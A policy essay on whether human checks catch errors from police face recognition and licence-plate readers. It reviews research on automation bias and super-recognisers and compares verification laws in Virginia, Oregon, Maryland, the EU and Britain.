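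The 39-point difference is only weak support for the old flight-simulation finding that people supervise a consistent machine less well. It depends on 30 answers, because each student saw only one pair of different people with a wrong label in the final block. Across all pairs with wrong labels, the difference between the second and third experiments wasn't statistically significant.

Planting test cases would make errors less rare and show how many of them reviewers catch. White and colleagues suggest slipping known matches into candidate lists. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who can't be guilty, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. A police force that did this would have to make sure nobody acted on a planted match.

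### What makes the human check better

The largest measured gain comes from choosing "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to match or remember faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), seven super-recognisers scored 76% on the passport candidate lists, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. The groups were small, so the seven-point difference between super-recognisers and examiners could easily be chance, but the 30-point gap between super-recognisers and students is too large to be easily explained by chance. *Selecting police super-recognisers* reports that police officers picked for this ability also did better in laboratory tests.

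Being good at recognising faces doesn't seem to protect people from being swayed. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants leaned towards what a fictional super-recogniser had supposedly decided, and those who were good with faces leaned just as much. A detective could also easily mistake a super-recogniser's confidence for proof. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that super-recognisers tend to give very confident answers, while trained examiners use the whole scale from "different" to "same".

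Training has helped less. Stewart and Kukucka describe its benefits as small and inconsistent, and Carragher and colleagues say face-matching ability is rather resistant to it. The Australian examiners had more training than their colleagues, but they may also have been better at matching faces to start with. Practice helps mainly when people find out whether they were right, and an officer who wrongly rejects an alert will probably never know. Many users have no training. A 2023 US government report, cited by Stewart and Kukucka, found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed a formal course.

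Combining separate judgements makes face matching more accurate. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues, compared professional examiners, super-recognisers, fingerprint examiners, students and four algorithms from 2015 to 2017. The best of those algorithms was more accurate than the typical examiner, and current algorithms are better still. Averaging several examiners' ratings was substantially more accurate than relying on one examiner. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), an article from UNSW, one of the researchers' universities, presents such combinations as a way to prevent serious mistakes.

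This only works if the judgements are independent. The reviewer in the example passed on 78 alerts, of which 6 were false and 72 true. If a second reviewer with the same error rates looks at them afresh, about 2 false alerts and 65 true ones remain. If the second reviewer simply agrees with the first, all 78 remain. Real reviewers will fall somewhere in between even if they never speak, because a close lookalike is likely to fool both. Similarly, Carragher and Hancock found that face pairs that were hard for their algorithm tended to be hard for people too.

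Hiding the first answer from the second reviewer should therefore help. Making reviewers decide before they see the computer's answer might also help, but the evidence for this is thin. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge each pair of faces after seeing it for two, five or ten seconds. The participants then saw the answer of a computer that was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. The computer helped most when they had only two seconds. But when it was wrong, accuracy fell at all three viewing times, so answering first didn't fully protect people. The experiment didn't test anyone who saw the computer's answer first, so it can't show whether deciding first is any better.

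Two experiments give little support for hiding similarity scores. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, the scores changed people's ratings but not whom they accused. Carragher and Hancock found no significant difference when they added a score to the computer's yes-or-no answer. Hiding a candidate's criminal record looks more useful, because records did affect whom people accused.

The layout of the screen can also affect how often people pick the wrong face. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) copied the Italian police's system, which returns 50 candidates for every search. Their 180 untrained participants studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in the list. When the face wasn't there, they made fewer wrong picks if the screen showed several candidates at once than if it showed them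 one at a time. Stewart and Kukucka recommend showing candidates one at a time, based on research with eyewitnesses. Police should probably test a layout on their own system before adopting it.

### Do the results apply to police officers?

Volunteers who earn a few pounds for a survey have less reason to be careful than an officer who might arrest the wrong person. But the passport officers were doing a version of their real job and did no better than students. Fingerprint examiners are professionals too. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which examiners changed 17% of their earlier decisions after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another, examiners were more likely to declare a match with the first print on a computer's list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order.

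Police pictures are also often worse than those used in the laboratory. The passport photos had to meet official standards, unlike the still that led to Robert Williams's arrest. Detectives can spend hours on a comparison instead of 18 seconds, which should help, but the extra time can't make up for detail missing from the picture.

The experiments test only how well people compare faces. Officers on the street can also ask questions, as they did with Shaun Thompson in London, so the experiments probably underestimate how many errors those officers catch. The results are a better guide to what happens when a detective compares two photos and then applies for a warrant.

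None of these experiments involved number plates. The randomised trial in Vallejo tested plate readers on patrol but did not measure how well officers spotted misreads. Comparing a plate with a line of text is much easier than comparing two strangers' faces, at least when the photo is sharp.

The findings about labels could still apply when a plate is blurred or half hidden. A dispatcher who has just read a 7 on the screen may see a 7 in a smudge that could also be a 3. Researchers could test this by showing dispatchers the same photos with a correct computer reading, a wrong one or none, and by varying how often the computer is wrong.

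## Laws that require a check before police act

Most of the checks described so far come from police policies, and officers who break a policy often face little punishment. Toledo, for example, gave Adrian Wilson a verbal reprimand for failing to verify Brandon Upchurch's plate. A law can add a consequence that the department doesn't control, such as keeping the evidence out of court.

Few legislatures require police to check an automated match before acting on it. News From The States reported that lawmakers in at least 16 American states introduced plate-reader bills in 2025, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted one. The table compares Virginia's law with a newer one from Oregon, Maryland's law on face recognition, a European Union rule and a British proposal.

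| Law | Required check | Who does it | What police must record | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, plates (2025) | Verification, or separate grounds for the stop | An officer | Stops that follow an alert, but not the check | Prosecutors can't use the resulting evidence |
| Oregon, plates (2026) | Verification | An officer | Searches of plate data | Civil penalties for intentional or grossly negligent violations |
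| Maryland, faces (2024) | Verification and corroboration | A trained person verifies; the law doesn't say who corroborates | Searches, and matches that police followed up | A match alone can't justify a warrant; courts may exclude evidence |
| EU, faces (from December 2027) | Verification by two people | Two people with competence, training and authority | Who verified the match | Depends partly on national law |
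| Britain, faces (proposed) | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Possibly an injunction against the force |

### Virginia: a confirmed match or another reason

In Denise Green's lawsuit, San Francisco conceded that an unconfirmed alert doesn't justify a stop. Virginia has made this a statewide rule in the Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, under which an alert "does not, by itself, constitute reasonable suspicion". Before stopping a car because of an alert, an officer must either develop independent reasonable suspicion or confirm that the "license plate or identifying characteristics of a vehicle" match the database entry.

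This would have prevented the stops in San Francisco and Toledo, where neither the plate nor the vehicle matched. But because of the word "or", a matching plate is enough even when the vehicle is obviously different. In Aurora, the plate on Brittney Gilliam's Dodge matched the entry, which was for a motorcycle. Requiring both to match would have prevented that stop, but it would also protect thieves who put stolen plates on other cars.

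The check also does not catch outdated entries. Virginia requires agencies to update their hot lists at least every 24 hours, or as soon as practicable after an update becomes available. Corrections therefore reach the lists quickly, but only after someone has made them.

If an officer skips the check, prosecutors can't use evidence obtained through the violation. This is stricter than the federal rule in *Herring*, which let prosecutors use evidence from an arrest on a withdrawn warrant. This rule does little for an innocent driver, because there is usually no evidence to exclude. The law doesn't provide for damages, and its criminal penalty applies to people who deliberately misuse the system or its data, not to an officer who forgets to read a plate.

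Since January 2026, Virginia officers have also had to document whether a stop began with an alert, according to the Virginian Review. Agencies must report the number of these stops, the reasons for the alerts, and the drivers' race, ethnicity, age and gender. The reason codes in Virginia State Police's *ALPR Reporting Requirements* (2025), which include missing persons and human trafficking, show why police were looking for the vehicle but not whether they stopped the right one.

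These reports will allow a comparison of drivers by race, which isn't possible from the cases in San Francisco, Aurora and Toledo. But the law doesn't require agencies to count wrong alerts, stops at gunpoint or drivers released without charge. The first annual reports are due in April 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether officers confirm alerts as the law requires.

Another part of the law bars agencies from sharing plate data with other states, but 20 of the 159 departments that responded to a state survey said they still gave out-of-state police access, according to WVTF's *Virginia police often search ALPR surveillance data for vague reasons* (2026). A survey could also ask whether officers confirm alerts, but departments may not know, because an officer's failure to look at the number plate may leave no record unless somebody reviews the body-camera footage.

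### Oregon and the other plate laws of 2026

Oregon's Senate Bill 1516 took effect when the governor signed it on 31 March 2026, according to *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (Nanguneri, 2026). Of the year's new plate-reader laws, it deals most directly with misreads. Hoodline's *Oregon Slaps New Limits on Plate Spies* (2026) reports that officers must visually confirm the plate before making a stop. Under this rule, Seth Kinkade would have had to compare the last letter of the SUV's plate in Sherwood before drawing a gun.

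The law also requires police to log each search of plate data, with the user, time, search terms and purpose. The log helps catch an officer who looks up a former partner, but it doesn't show whether anybody read the plate before a stop. The civil penalties apply to intentional or grossly negligent violations, so an officer who was merely careless might not face them. People can sue vendors that misuse or improperly disclose plate data, but that wouldn't help a driver whom police stopped because of a misread plate. The law is too new for any published evidence of its effect on wrongful stops.

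Washington's governor signed a plate-reader law the day before. The limits described in Spokane Public Radio's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026) cover which crimes police may investigate with the cameras, who may receive the data and how long police may keep it. Like Virginia, Washington requires police to delete the data after 21 days, with exceptions for evidence. Deletion protects drivers' privacy but can also destroy records that would clear somebody. Under a 21-day limit, the records that might have confirmed Hugo Parra's route in San Diego could have been gone by the time he left jail.

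A 2026 bill in the Arizona Legislature would require officers, "if practicable", to verify an alert through a central police database before they take enforcement action based only on that alert. The check could reveal a changed listing but not necessarily a misread plate, because an officer might look up the wrong number, as the dispatcher did in San Francisco.

### Maryland: a match needs other evidence

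The Maryland General Assembly's *Chapter 808 (Senate Bill 182)* (2024), in force since October 2024, requires both verification and corroboration of a face match. The match can't be the "sole basis" for probable cause or for identifying somebody. Police need "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification".

Read literally, the passage requires other evidence strong enough to justify the arrest by itself, so the match adds nothing to the warrant application. A court could also read it more loosely, so that the match and weaker evidence together are enough. The difference would matter in a case like Robert Dillon's, where police had a match and a line-up. The law doesn't specify whether a witness's choice counts as "independently obtained" when the software found the suspect for the line-up. Detroit's settlement is clearer because it requires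 further evidence even after a witness has picked the suspect.

Maryland forbids police from telling a witness before a line-up that face recognition identified the suspect. The rule would have kept the security consultant in Williams's case from learning about the match, but the consultant could still have chosen Williams because he looked like the man in the video.

Somebody with state training must also have "independently verified" a match before police use it for any purpose in an investigation. The state had until 30 June 2026, 21 months after the law took effect, to develop the training. The law doesn't describe what the verifier should do or set a minimum picture quality. The *Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2024) from MCAC, Maryland's police intelligence centre, repeats the duty without adding a method, so a second look at the same two photos might satisfy it.

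Maryland's law may prevent more errors by limiting which searches police can run. It allows searches in investigations of violent crimes, human trafficking, stalking and certain other offences, but generally not shoplifting or bank fraud. It also bans live face recognition in criminal investigations. Michigan's search for the Shinola thief and Kentucky's search for the man with the fake cheque would probably have been illegal in Maryland.

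These limits may have a gap because they cover technology used "by or at the direction of" a law enforcement agency. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator told Maryland police that face recognition had suggested her. If a bank runs a search on its own initiative and sends the police a name, the law doesn't seem to apply, including its requirement for other evidence.

Maryland prosecutors must tell the defence that police used face recognition, which databases they searched and which results they followed up. In Randal Reid's case, a detective's affidavit attributed the match to "a credible source". A Maryland detective couldn't conceal a match that way for the whole case. But disclosure happens after somebody has been charged, and it leaves out candidates whom police ignored, so a defendant might never learn that the same search had returned a more likely suspect.

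The law's sanctions have gaps. Courts must exclude a match "generated" in violation of its rules on searches, along with evidence derived from that match, subject to some exceptions. If police run a lawful search but don't verify the result, a prosecutor could argue that the exclusion rule doesn't apply because the violation came after the match was generated. A warrant that breaks the sole-basis rule lacks probable cause, and the defence can challenge it on that ground. Anyone can sue a department to make it comply, but the law doesn't provide damages for a wrongful arrest.

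Maryland departments must audit their compliance every year and publish how many searches they ran and how many matches they followed up. They don't have to count arrests or mistaken identifications, so the reports can't show whether the law prevents wrongful arrests. No independent study of the law's effect seems to have been published.

### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act requires human checks before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, which includes live face recognition and searches of recorded video. Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using the system may take no action or decision based on an identification until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". The rule doesn't cover plate readers, because a number plate isn't biometric data.

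The rule isn't in effect yet, so there can be no evidence of compliance. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same date for this article's duties on systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification.

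Police in some countries may never have to follow the rule. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". A law has to provide for the exemption, but Article 14 sets no test for what counts as disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the main users of these systems, so the exemptions could cover much of what the rule was meant to control.

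The obvious argument for exempting live alerts from a two-person check is speed. Someone walking past a camera covers about 40 metres in 30 seconds, so the person may be gone before a second officer has looked at the pictures. A detective working from a shop video has time for a second check. A country could therefore exempt live alerts and still require two people to verify a database match before an arrest.

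The second person also has to reach an independent judgement. The Act's recital 73, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. The word "separately" in the article suggests that neither should just approve the other's answer, but the article doesn't require hiding the first answer from the second reviewer. Extra reviewers don't guarantee a correct answer. Detroit already required a second examiner and a supervisor when police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff.

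Two people who check the same pictures are still only verifying the match. Article 26 of the Act comes closer to requiring corroboration, because it bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a search of recorded images. But "solely" leaves it unclear, as in Jacksonville Beach, how much other evidence is enough.

The Act also requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified a match. An inspector could therefore check that two people did so, but not whether they looked carefully. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. One such experiment would be to plant known mismatches among the matches that reviewers check. Member states decide how far fines apply to public authorities, so the penalty for a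 police force may differ between countries.

Article 14 also names automation bias and requires developers to supply systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of it. Awareness alone may not help much, since the students in Fysh and Bindemann's study knew that some of the computer's labels were wrong and still often accepted them.

### Britain's promised law

Britain has no specific law that requires a check on a face match. The High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy in April 2026, but a police force can rewrite its own policy.

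On 4 November 2026, the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for the police and a new independent oversight body. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds a legal code of practice and independent testing for bias. If a force broke the rules, the new body could in extreme cases seek an injunction to stop it from using the technology. An injunction could change a force's behaviour, but it wouldn't compensate somebody like Shaun Thompson.

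The law would also restrict face recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. This could raise the share of alerts that are correct, since the trial at London's railway stations went wrong mainly because hardly anyone on the watchlist seems to have walked past. But the condition is weak, because an officer could say that wanted people "could" be present on almost any busy street.

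The announcement doesn't specify who must verify an alert or what an officer needs before detaining someone. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, supports the plan because, he says, a "real police officer" makes the final decision. Officers made the decisions in Thompson's stop too, and they kept questioning him despite their doubts, which shows that leaving the decision to an officer isn't much of a safeguard without further rules.

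In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan but asks which safeguards will be in the Act and which in the code. Ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act. The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new law, had not reached Parliament when Webster issued the statement on 17 November. Eight days later, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including possible bias in face recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026).

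### Delay, officer safety and lost cases

Police argue against mandatory checks because they take time, may put officers in danger and may let guilty people go. Lawmakers have allowed for these concerns, as in the EU's exemption and Arizona's "if practicable" wording.

Reading a plate takes seconds, so delay is a weak objection to requiring it. Sergeant Kim did not read the plate on Green's Lexus even when he was stopped right behind it at a red light. Delay is a stronger objection to requiring officers to phone the agency that listed the car, because the car may be gone before anyone answers. A law could require the call unless waiting would put somebody in immediate danger, and require officers who skip it to record why.

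Officer safety is an argument both for and against requiring a check. Following a car closely to read its plate may alert an armed driver. But officers often wait for backup in a high-risk stop, and they can use that time to check. An unnecessary stop at gunpoint is also dangerous for everyone there, including the officers.

A drawback of these rules is that some cases are lost. Maryland's rule bars police from arresting a suspect when the only evidence is a face match, even if the match is right. Excluding evidence can also let a guilty person go free because an officer made a mistake. Supporters of the rules can reply that arresting the wrong person doesn't solve the case either. While Florida troopers pursued Lindsey Isaacs, prosecutors didn't charge the maroon Durango's driver for more than seven months.

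Nobody seems to have counted the cases that police lose because of these laws, but the industry doesn't expect Maryland's to hamper investigations much. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, supported the sole-basis rule in *Maryland Set to Enact Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use* (2024) and said the bill avoided "undue limits on investigative tools". Its support undercuts the claim that requiring corroboration makes the technology useless, though a sceptic could take it as a sign that the rule is too weak.

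### Do checks make mass scanning acceptable?

Some civil liberties groups object to the whole approach. Even if officers verify every alert, the cameras still scan everyone who passes. A law that regulates the alerts may make this scanning look legitimate and encourage more of it. Critics of Washington's plate-reader law argued that it effectively approves mass surveillance, according to Hoodline's *Washington License Plate Spy Cams Ignite Privacy Firestorm* (2026). The law's supporters call it a compromise that keeps a useful investigative tool, and the governor said it "strikes a balance".

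Supporters can also reply that police scan faces with or without a law. In *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch complains that face recognition spread through British policing "despite any specific legislation governing" its use. If the technology could spread without a law, refusing to pass one won't end its use, and people whom police wrongly stop would have fewer protections.

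But the British plans partly support the critics, because wider use is one of the new law's aims. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) agrees that the present law gives the police too little confidence to use face recognition where appropriate. The Home Office also wants the new framework to support the adoption of new surveillance technologies.

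Requiring police to check a person's identity also doesn't limit whom they look for. The Home Office reports that officers at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. Officers could have verified all 86 matches correctly and still stopped 79 people without finding grounds to arrest them. The government would argue that checking on registered offenders is legitimate even when most are obeying their conditions. Verifying or corroborating matches can't settle that dispute about the watchlist's purpose.

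Laws can also combine regulation with prohibition. Maryland bans live face recognition in criminal investigations but allows database searches for some crimes. In June, digital rights groups sent Britain's Home Office a list of "minimum, necessary" protections for the new law, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). Strict rules can also accompany a drop in use. Detroit never banned the technology, but its face searches fell sharply as the city tightened its rules.
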